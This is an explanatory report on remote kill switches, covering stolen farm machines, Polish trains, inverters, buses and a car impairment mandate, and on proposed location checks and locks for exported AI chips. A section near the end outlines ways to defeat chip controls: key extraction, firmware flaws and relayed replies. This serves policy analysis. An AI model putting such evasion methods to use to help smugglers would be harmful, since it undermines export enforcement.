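In spring 2022 Russian troops looted 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They shipped machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found they couldn't use them because someone had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. GPS data last placed the equipment in the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt, *Farm Equipment* reported.

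The lock seems to have worked at first, but DW pointed out that the story rests on one unnamed source. CNN's source also said that consultants in Russia were trying to bypass the protection, and it is unclear whether they succeeded. Even if they failed, the theft may still have been profitable. A combine harvester costs about $300,000, and its engine and other parts could easily be worth more than it cost the looters to haul it away.

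Samsung used a similar switch after looters raided its distribution center at Cato Ridge, South Africa, in July 2021. When someone connects one of the stolen televisions to the internet, a Samsung server recognizes its serial number and disables all its functions, OFM reported. Samsung said it wanted to discourage the resale of stolen sets. It had the serial numbers because the televisions came from its own warehouse (Tom's Guide, *Samsung using little-known ‘kill switch’ to brick stolen TVs*, 2021). A burglary victim may not have kept the serial number of a stolen television.

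The stolen televisions probably kept some value, although MobileSyrup called them worthless. Samsung's block works only once a set is online, according to The Next Web's *Samsung says it can remotely brick any of its TVs* (2021), so a thief could presumably keep one offline and use it to watch broadcasts or play discs. It is hard to say how well the block worked, because the number of stolen sets is unknown. Customers can get a wrongly blocked set working again by emailing proof of purchase, SpeedGuide's *Samsung can remotely disable stolen TVs* (2021) reported, though this puts the burden of proof on innocent buyers.

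### Lenders and a stolen password

Borrowers consent to starter cutoffs in their cars, at least on paper. They accept the device in return for credit they could not otherwise get, according to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. The lender can then pressure a borrower without sending someone to repossess the car. But borrowers who cannot drive to work may lose their jobs, which makes them less likely to repay the loan.

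*Under the Hood* (Belles) reports that the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, has accused car lenders of "unfairly engaging devices that interfered with driving". In US consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The finding did not ban the devices, so borrowers depend on regulators to keep checking how lenders use them. The Consumer Federation of America (August 2025) warned that such conduct would spread if the CFPB dismantled much of its supervision of car lending.

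A regulator that watches lenders would not necessarily have prevented a 2010 intrusion in Austin, Texas. Someone got into the web service that a car dealership, Texas Auto Center, used to control its starter cutoffs, and disabled more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with felony breach of computer security. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that drivers had to call tow trucks and missed work without pay.

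The dealership had closed the man's account when it laid him off, but he allegedly used a colleague's. According to a Wired report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010), he first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically. One ordinary employee's password was evidently enough to disable any car on the list. Requiring a second person to approve each shutdown, or limiting the number of shutdowns per day, might have stopped him after a few cars.

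The dealership also took time to recognize the attack. Its manager at first blamed mechanical failure, and some customers could silence their horns only by removing the battery, according to the Wired story reposted by PogoWasRight. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reported that the trouble ended when the dealership reset its passwords. An intruder with similar access to the switches on AI chips could do far more damage, since one data center may hold 100,000 chips.

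### Trains that would not start after a repair

A dispute in Poland over trains made by Newag concerns a lock that the trains' operators apparently did not know about. After an independent repair company, SPS, serviced some of Newag's Impuls trains, they would not start. SPS's contract with the operator, Lower Silesian Railways, imposed a penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay, so SPS hired a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector. According to RAILTARGET, the researchers got the first train running just before the operator could have canceled the contract.

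The group then spent months working out why the trains had stopped. In 2023, according to Rolling Stock World, it announced that it had found undocumented code that locked a train when it was in an independent workshop or had traveled a million kilometers. The software contained the GPS coordinates of Polish repair yards. Newag denies building in such locks. It blamed a "safety system", but its 20,000 pages of production documents did not mention one. Poland's national computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

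If those conclusions are right, nobody had to send a signal to stop a train. The lock depended on where the train was, so keeping the train off the internet would not have helped. Secrecy made the lock more damaging, because SPS had to pay penalties while it looked for a fault that no manual described. Austin's borrowers at least knew that their cars had a cutoff. Designers of AI chips have proposed similar limits based on location, and chip buyers may be reluctant to trust any that they cannot inspect.

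### Disablement across borders

In November 2024, solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. The affected inverters contained hardware and software from Deye, a Chinese manufacturer that also supplies the US brand Sol-Ark.

The companies gave different accounts. Deye told heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that "a few inverters" in the United States had shown a message, and that the company had not remotely controlled or affected them. Sol-Ark distanced itself from the shutdown and said it had no control over Deye's actions. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that the affected inverters were Deye devices that Sol-Ark had not supplied, and that inverters without an internet connection would keep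 working.

Deye's denial could be literally true if the inverters automatically checked their own location, since nobody would then have had to send a command. But if only connected inverters stopped, that check must have used the internet. The number of inverters affected is also uncertain. Just Security later wrote that the maker had bricked devices "nationwide", which is hard to reconcile with Deye's "few", and neither gives a count.

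This is the closest consumer parallel to a diverted AI chip. The inverters had apparently reached US homes outside the authorized sales channel, and they were disabled there. The homeowners may not have known anything was wrong with the sale, but they lost their equipment. A smuggler would probably have kept the inverters offline. Sol-Ark offered the homeowners discounted replacements, which helped them but also brought the company new customers.

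A maker's access to its products can also let in outsiders. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in the online platforms that Deye and Solarman use to manage solar installations. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* estimated that 195 gigawatts of capacity was at risk, about 20% of the world's solar output. The United States uses about 460 gigawatts on average, and solar panels produce far less than their full capacity most of the time, so the paper is wrong that this could power the entire country. But suddenly losing even a small part of that capacity could destabilize a power grid.

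Norway's inquiry into Chinese-made buses concerned a possible shutdown rather than an actual one. Ruter, which runs half of the country's public transport, drove a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL into underground mines to block outside signals. It found that Yutong could access the control systems of its bus for updates and diagnostics, and that "in theory, this could be exploited to affect the bus", according to MCAC's *Chinese-made buses in Norway can be halted remotely, spurring increased security*. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong has this access to each bus individually.

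Yutong disputes that it can control steering or brakes remotely, and says its remote features cover only things like climate control and lighting, according to Particle News. Even if that is true of the buses' current software, a company that can install new software on a bus can in principle install software that stops the bus, unless its critical systems are kept separate from the updates. Many other products that accept updates from their makers have the same weakness, whether or not anyone planned a kill switch.

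The VDL bus showed no such risk, but it was also older, so the difference may have as much to do with age as with country. European and American makers also update newer vehicles remotely. Governments have still focused on China, partly because of how many Chinese buses are in use. Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to heise online's *Investigation*, and Denmark has 262. RSIS (2026) reported that Britain opened an inquiry in November 2025 and concluded in January 2026 that someone could technically disable the buses remotely.

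A remote switch might stop an invader from using chipmaking machines in Taiwan. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC uses them in Taiwan to make most of the world's supply. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing anonymous sources, that both companies have ways to disable the machines if China invades. ASML assured the Dutch government of this after US officials privately raised the danger of an invasion. ASML declined to comment on a kill switch, and it is unclear how one would work.

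ASML's machines might not need a remote kill switch. Each costs over €200 million and would stop working without specialist technicians, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. This dependence works much like a fail-closed switch, so an invader cannot get around it by blocking a signal. But the machines may run long enough after the technicians leave for an invader to get some use from them, and they would also stop if the technicians left because ordinary business relations had broken down.

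### The impaired-driving rule

The US Congress has ordered technology that could stop people from driving their own cars. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to require new cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The technology may monitor how the person drives, check their blood alcohol against the legal limit, or both. The detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

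The law is meant to reduce drunk driving. In 2023, US crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per deciliter killed 12,429 people, about 30% of all traffic deaths, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

Opponents call the requirement a kill switch. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) rejects the term and quotes its own safety expert as saying that no government-controlled kill switch exists. The expert is right that the law does not require a way for police or officials to stop a car remotely. The car would act on its own sensors, which makes the technology more like an immobilizer in this respect. But unlike an immobilizer, it could prevent the owner from driving even with the right key. The term is therefore misleading about who would control the switch, though it describes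 the possible effect on a driver more fairly.

Blaze Media, which opposes the mandate, concedes that remote shutdown by the government may not be possible today. It argues that once every car has the hardware, expanding its use would be a political decision. The Norwegian bus tests give this some support, since remote updates can change what a vehicle does after its sale. A rule could reduce the risk by requiring the system to work with no outside connection. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, wants the sensors to collect only the data they need and send none of it to the maker or data brokers.

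Accuracy is a more immediate obstacle. NHTSA cites estimates that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, about 127 million of them with an alcohol-impaired driver. The table assumes that every car has the technology and that the error rate is the same for sober and impaired drivers.

| Accuracy on each trip | Sober trips wrongly blocked per year | Impaired trips missed per year | Share of all blocked trips that were sober |
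|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 13,000 | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,300 | 2% |

At 99.9% accuracy, most of the drivers the technology stopped would be sober, because sober trips are far more common than impaired ones. Each of the country's roughly 235 million licensed drivers would be wrongly blocked about once a year. NHTSA gives a lower estimate for this level of accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. The agency does not show its calculation, but it may have assumed that only some cars would have the technology. The number of impaired trips is also uncertain, and the more there are, the smaller the share of stopped drivers who would be sober.

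NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%. It says breath-test locks, which drivers have to blow into, already work for people with drunk-driving convictions. These people are presumably impaired more often than average, so a smaller share of the drivers the locks stop will be sober.

The regulator also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving. Keeping a parked car from starting is fairly safe, but stopping one in a traffic lane could cause a crash. An emergency shutdown has a similar problem whenever a machine is doing something dangerous to interrupt.

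NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for issuing a rule, and the law allows an extension to November 15, 2027. In February 2026 the agency told Congress that no product on the market could passively and accurately detect alcohol impairment, and it gave no date for a rule. It still had not proposed one in late October, according to an opponent's column, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026).

Efforts to stop the mandate had not succeeded by then either, and the dispute continues even though no car yet contains the required switch. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268–164 against an amendment to block the mandate's funding. Other members proposed repeal amendments in April and May. In July Representative Scott Perry was promoting a bill called the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost, according to *Joe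 Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (McGreevy, 2026).

### How holders respond

The simplest response is to disconnect the product. K24 TV reported that after Samsung announced its television block, one person called it more reason "never to connect a TV set to the internet". The owner loses little by doing this if the product works well offline. Ruter offered to remove the SIM cards that connect its Yutong buses to the mobile network, but a bus without one also loses remote diagnostics and security updates. Ruter therefore planned to delay and inspect updates before they reached the buses, and to add firewalls. Those measures are possible for a big transport company but probably not for a homeowner with a solar inverter.

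Holders can also **modify** the product. Lawful owners have an advantage over thieves because they can openly hire experts, publish what they find and ask the authorities for help. Dragon Sector could work openly, and its findings could help every operator with the same trains. Brookman fears that drivers who don't trust monitoring systems to protect their privacy will try to defeat the systems or avoid cars that have them. A government that relies on a shutdown switch may face skilled and respectable opponents as well as criminals.

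Before buying, a customer can **choose another supplier**. Ruter planned stricter rules for its future purchases, and the FCC has added foreign-produced power inverters to its list of equipment it considers a national security risk. To count as domestic under that rule, an inverter generally has to be made in the United States with at least 65% US components by cost, rising to 75% from 2029, according to SunSpec. Switching is harder when there are few suppliers. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, had more than half of the global inverter market in 2023, according to PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*. TSMC has no alternative to ASML's most advanced machines.

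Finally, both sides **go to court or lobby** for new laws. Newag demanded that operators withdraw the repaired trains, saying that hackers had tampered with them and they might be unsafe, 404 Media reported. It then sued SPS and Dragon Sector for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million. In the copyright suit, Newag stated that the researchers had installed no modified software, which undercuts its safety complaint. SPS prepared a counterclaim for an apology and damages, and Polish prosecutors and competition authorities took up the case. Makers can use copyright law against anyone who examines their software, although the European Union's top court has confirmed that the law allows reverse engineering in some situations.

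In the United States, owners and repairers are seeking a general right to repair. In May 2026 a House committee voted 48–1 for a bill that includes repair-access rules for vehicles, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. Better access would make it harder for makers to shut out independent workshops with software. But car thieves have already misused repair tools to program new keys, so lawmakers who widen access also have to consider who else will get the tools.

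## How could a control on an AI chip work?

A control on an AI chip can report something about the chip, such as where it is, or limit what the chip can do. Reporting controls are much more developed. Nvidia's software already checks the identity and firmware of its newest chips, and a rudimentary prototype can estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies. Controls that could limit a chip based on those reports exist mainly as designs.

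| Mechanism | What it does | What happens offline | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification by reply time | Shows how far away the chip can be at most | The chip keeps running, but its silence is a warning sign | Rudimentary prototype |
| Remote attestation | Shows which firmware the chip runs | The chip keeps running | Commercial product |
| Offline license | Permits a set amount of work | The chip runs until the license is used up, then stops or slows (fail-closed) | Designs |
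| Remote disablement | Stops the chip on command | The chip keeps running (fail-open) | Nvidia says its chips don't have it |
| Cluster limit | Slows communication with unapproved chips | The limit stays in force (fail-closed) | Proposals |
| Sealed enclosure that reacts to tampering | Disables the chip if someone breaks in | The enclosure still reacts (fail-closed) | Proposals for AI chips |

### Locating a chip by its reply time

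Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. In general,

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The reply time gives only a maximum distance. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can add more delay by holding back the reply, but can't shorten the time light needs to make the trip, so a fast reply rules out distant places. A slow reply shows very little, because a chip that takes 150 milliseconds to answer could be 15,000 km away, or in the next building with a bad connection.

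The test works best if owners have to prove that their chips are somewhere permitted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners show their chips are not in China. If the chips answer too slowly, the owner has not proved that they are somewhere permitted, and officials can ask why the answer was slow. Deliberate delay may also look suspicious. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a delay widens the range of possible locations, perhaps to the entire globe.

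The required reply time depends on the distance from the server to the nearest forbidden country. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. Even over radio links, which carry signals at about 300,000 km per second, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. But parts of Taiwan are less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland. A server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could take up much of that time.

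A full system needs more than one server. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design document informed by interviews with seven computer scientists, sets out the process roughly as follows:

1. The organization running the system rents "landmark" servers at known places, with more of them near restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
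3. The chip's owner opens a path through the data center's firewall, which would normally block messages from outside.
4. The chip proves its identity with a secret key that the maker built into it.
5. Several landmarks each time a series of messages, typically 20, and keep the fastest reply.
6. The system turns each time into a distance and finds the region that fits all of them.
7. It repeats the measurements over hours or days and flags a chip only if the results are consistently suspicious.

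Most AI chips can't carry on this exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. The design has to keep that processor from copying the chip's key. Otherwise, a processor in a permitted country could use the copied key to answer for a chip somewhere else.

According to AI Frontiers, the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on H100s.

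Researchers have measured location accuracy mainly on other computers. The design document cites one experiment in Europe that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and one in the United States that was similarly precise using 450. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighboring data centers from each other.

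This precision makes the result somewhat less certain. Suppose that messages near one landmark usually cover only 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. The system would then place the sender of a 10-millisecond reply within 600 km. But with a fast, direct cable, the sender could be almost 1,000 km away. Such cables are available, because companies lease out unused "dark" fiber. Replies over them can arrive faster than an estimate based on ordinary internet traffic assumes, though not faster than the physical limit allows.

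Even a perfect measurement shows only that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show who was using the chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would pass the same test whether it ran cloud services for an American company or trained models for an intermediary with ties to China.

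The check also can't find a chip in a shipping crate, because it starts only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. If a smuggler never connects the chip, the system gets no reply. A missing reply is useful only if officials know which chips should reply, so several proposals include a central register of chips and their owners.

GPS would be more precise, but it is easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 meters and that faking its signal can cost as little as $200. Data center walls may also block the satellite signals. Methods that rely on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers have similar security problems.

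Reply-time checks are cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give higher estimates of up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. AI Frontiers mentions a smuggling deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips went to Russia for $300 million, or about $37,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 350 chips.

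### Remote attestation and Nvidia's software

Remote attestation lets a chip prove which firmware it is running. In Nvidia's version, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the results with a key that Nvidia has certified. An Nvidia server compares the results with reference values from when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand in Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring data centers.

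Passing attestation means that a genuine chip was running a known version of the firmware. That version may still have bugs, and the result doesn't show what the customer is computing. An offline chip can't send its measurements but keeps running, so attestation alone doesn't prevent its use. Most of the other controls still depend on attestation, because a location check or license in the firmware is of little use if the holder can replace the firmware unnoticed.

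Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper chips, but it offers attestation only for the two newest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This matters because Hopper includes the H200, which the US government may now allow into China. Hopper hardware does support attestation, since Intel has a service that attests H100s. Nvidia is now trying to extend attestation from single chips to whole racks, in which dozens of GPUs, processors and switches work as one system, according to a talk listed by CC Summit (2026).

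Nvidia has said less about how its software establishes location. When it announced the monitoring software in December 2025, Nvidia called it optional and read-only, and said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It told Wccftech that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a method based on delays in communication with its servers, and that the method would appear first on Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's May 2026 technical description of Fleet Intelligence explains the attestation and does not mention timing replies.

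On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

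The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that point. For comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers won't install the software on those chips. The requirement could still expose a neocloud that bought 5,000 chips and can account for only 3,000, if someone compares the software's reports with sales records.

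Nvidia may be able to do more than it has announced. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill on location checks, recalls company representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The US semiconductor industry's trade body had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review, which got no confirmation from Nvidia. The H100 prototype makes his account easier to believe.

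### CSET's comparison

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five groups of methods for locating chips: physical inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and reply-time checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and reply-time checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

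If the Fleet Intelligence software mostly reports where customers say their chips are, it resembles the inventory tools that failed. If it times replies to Nvidia's servers, it is closer to the method CSET prefers.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that had passed and the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the reply-time system. This is plausible, because checking another thousand chips costs little once the servers and firmware exist, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site. But nobody has yet run a reply-time system on a large fleet, so the simulation depends on assumed costs and detection rates.

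CSET concluded that the best approach would probably be a reply-time system with a few physical inspections. The system can detect that a chip has stopped replying, but someone may have to visit the data center to find out why.

Inspectors can check a random sample of a customer's chips on a visit instead of every chip. If 10% of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). The inspectors must draw the sample from sales records, because a sample of the chips the customer presents would never include a missing one.

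Smugglers can also deceive inspectors in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to hide that the real servers had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. They also suggest attestation as a stronger way to confirm a chip's identity, because a replica could not pass it.

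The two studies disagree about asking owners to send chips in for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective if owners have only 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a place such as a US embassy. They think it would cause little disruption, since one study found that data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. CSET considers mailed-in chips not secure enough. The disagreement may be about whether embassy staff could spot a chip with a swapped serial number.

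### From a report to a lock

Location checks and attestation give officials information, but they don't stop a smuggled chip from working. In 2024, researchers were already proposing locks that would do so. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) discussed operating licenses for chips, and a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues suggested slowing the links between them. IAPS cited both when it described "region locking", in which a chip stops or slows down if it can't verify its location. Many printers already have a similar lock that rejects ink cartridges from the wrong region.

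A lock makes false alarms much more harmful. If a damaged cable delays the replies from a data center with 100,000 chips, a reporting system gives an analyst a false alarm to sort out, while a strict lock stops all 100,000 chips. Repeating the test doesn't help until someone fixes the cable. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore recommends locks only after thorough testing. A grace period would protect honest owners, but it would also give smugglers more time to use their chips.

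The lock must also resist someone with physical access to the chip. AI Frontiers suggests that secure "geofencing", which disables or limits a chip outside permitted places, may require bigger changes to chips than location reporting does.

Offline licenses, like the ones in Petrie's off-switch, don't need a constant connection. Each is a short signed message that permits a specific chip to do a certain amount of work. It can arrive over the internet or on a memory stick. Before adding to its allowance, the chip checks that the signature is valid and that it hasn't used the license before. The chip therefore needs its own identity, the issuer's public key, a counter that survives a power cut, and a circuit that can halt the computation.

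Petrie's design counts operations. A three-day license for an H100 running at peak speed would cover about 2.6 × 10²⁰ of them. With this method, the chip doesn't need a clock that its holder can't tamper with, but an idle chip keeps its allowance indefinitely. Making licenses expire on a set date would require such a clock.

Licenses can also reinforce the reporting systems, because an issuer could refuse to renew a chip's license until the chip passed a location check and an attestation.

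Remote disablement is simpler. The chip receives a command, checks that it comes from someone authorized to give it, and stops. The designer doesn't have to protect a counter or a clock, but the command has to reach the chip, so a smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip offline. Fleet Intelligence can't currently disable a chip this way, because it can't change a GPU's settings.

Nvidia also objects that such switches would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily. The Texas car dealership case, in which one stolen password was enough to disable more than 100 cars, suggests that this concern is serious. Licenses have a similar weakness, since anyone who can block renewals can eventually stop every chip that depends on them.

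### Limits on clusters

Another option is to let each chip run but prevent the holder from combining many of them. Slow links between chips can make a big cluster nearly useless for training a large model. Each chip could identify its neighbors by their keys and communicate at full speed only with an approved group. This would require changing the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves.

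If the largest permitted group were 256 H100s, it would need over 12 years at full speed to perform the 10²⁶ operations that 100,000 H100s could do in 12 days. The limit is fail-closed because fast communication requires approval and the chips can enforce the rule without an outside signal.

This control would do much less to stop the holder from running a finished model, which usually takes far fewer chips than training one. Better methods of training over slow connections, like those in Ansari's survey, would weaken it further. It could also hinder legitimate customers, who connect their chips in many ways. O'Gara and colleagues note that any mechanism would have to adapt to various chip designs and network layouts.

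### Sealed enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. It doesn't stop the chip, and it helps only if an inspector checks it. A tamper-responsive enclosure, unlike a tamper-evident one, is fail-closed, because it has sensors that detect a break-in and then erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, combine such an enclosure with a small secure processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the enclosure holds both the AI chip and a processor that all parties trust. The processor answers location checks, and an attempt to tamper with it or extract its key could make the AI chip destroy itself. The guarantees are "flexible" because the processor can enforce different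 rules without anyone redesigning the AI chip.

Keeping the control next to the chip should also save time. The same paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting the system to existing chips another year. Fitting it requires access to those chips, and smugglers will not bring theirs in, so the system would not reach them, just as Hyundai's dealer-installed update did not reach cars that thieves already had.

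False alarms are a particular problem if the response is permanent. If one chip in a thousand were destroyed by a false alarm each year, a data center with 100,000 chips at $37,000 each would lose $3.7 million a year. The enclosure must also let out several hundred watts of heat and allow very fast data connections, without giving an attacker an easy way in. Banks use tamper-responsive devices to protect their encryption keys, but those devices are much easier to cool than an AI chip.

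### How attackers could defeat the controls

Tests have mostly covered whether these mechanisms work, and much less whether they resist attack. The H100 prototype shows that an existing chip can take part in a timed exchange, and years of research on ordinary computers suggest that such exchanges can correctly identify the country a computer is in. Neither shows how long the system would resist attack by engineers who own the chip and can take it apart.

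Stealing a chip's key would defeat the reply-time check. A device near a landmark could then answer for a chip in China, and its replies would arrive within the expected time. Nvidia puts the secret key on the chip itself, which makes it very difficult to remove, Petrie told AI Frontiers. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could still extract it. If every chip has a different key, though, a smuggler has to extract each one separately, which makes moving thousands of chips much more expensive.

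Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the tiny physical differences between chips, instead of by a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a real system would have to distinguish many more GPUs. If one chip in 10,000 could be mistaken for any given chip, a fleet of a million would contain about 100 lookalikes for each. The fingerprint must also stay recognizable as a chip heats up and ages, and be hard for other hardware to imitate.

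A firmware flaw could be worse than a stolen key, because one method might work on every chip with the same firmware. The maker can fix the flaw with an update, but smugglers have good reason to refuse it. A license system could require the update before renewal, unless the flaw also lets the holder use the chip without a valid license. Public testing before release would help, as the weak ciphers in car keys showed.

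Physical tampering is the hardest kind of attack to rule out. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, among the problems that still need research. A government laboratory could spend years learning to defeat the control on one chip, and ruin many others in the process. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how easily the laboratory can then repeat the attack on the rest of its chips.

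Relayed replies threaten a timed check less than they threatened keyless cars that did not measure the delay. Relaying a message between Malaysia and China adds a delay that the landmarks would detect. To hide it, attackers would need an unusually fast cable or control of some of the landmarks, whose clocks they could then falsify. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries as a defense. The landmarks can also check one another's results, so the system stays accurate even if attackers control a few of them.

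## Who wants controls on AI chips required, and who opposes them?

In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring a way to check whether exported AI chips had ended up in forbidden countries. The measure, the Chip Security Act, would not require a kill switch. Lawmakers in both parties, AI safety advocates and companies that sell location technology support it. The chip industry has fought it, although Nvidia now plans to impose its own check on some customers.

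### The bill's route through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the original deadline as 180 days after enactment. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for AI chips, which helped the sponsors but did not commit the government to any action.

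The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. By then the deadline had been extended to a year. Rehman (2026) assumes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that industry pressure caused the extension, but gives no direct evidence.

In June Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure that might never get its own vote can become law this way, but negotiators can also drop it quietly. In 2025 Congress left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies were lobbying again in September to remove or soften export limits in the new defense bill. By mid-October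 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, the final text was not public and neither chamber had voted on it.

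### What the June 2026 text requires

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the best guide to the final wording, though negotiators may have changed it since. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require "a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary chooses. The requirement would cover chips for AI data centers, including those that change hands within a foreign country.

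The June wording gives the Commerce Department more freedom than the committee's March version, which applied the duty "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June wording, the duty applies only as far as it matches recommendations that the Secretary would make to Congress, so an unenthusiastic Secretary could limit it by recommending little.

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on December 31, 2026.

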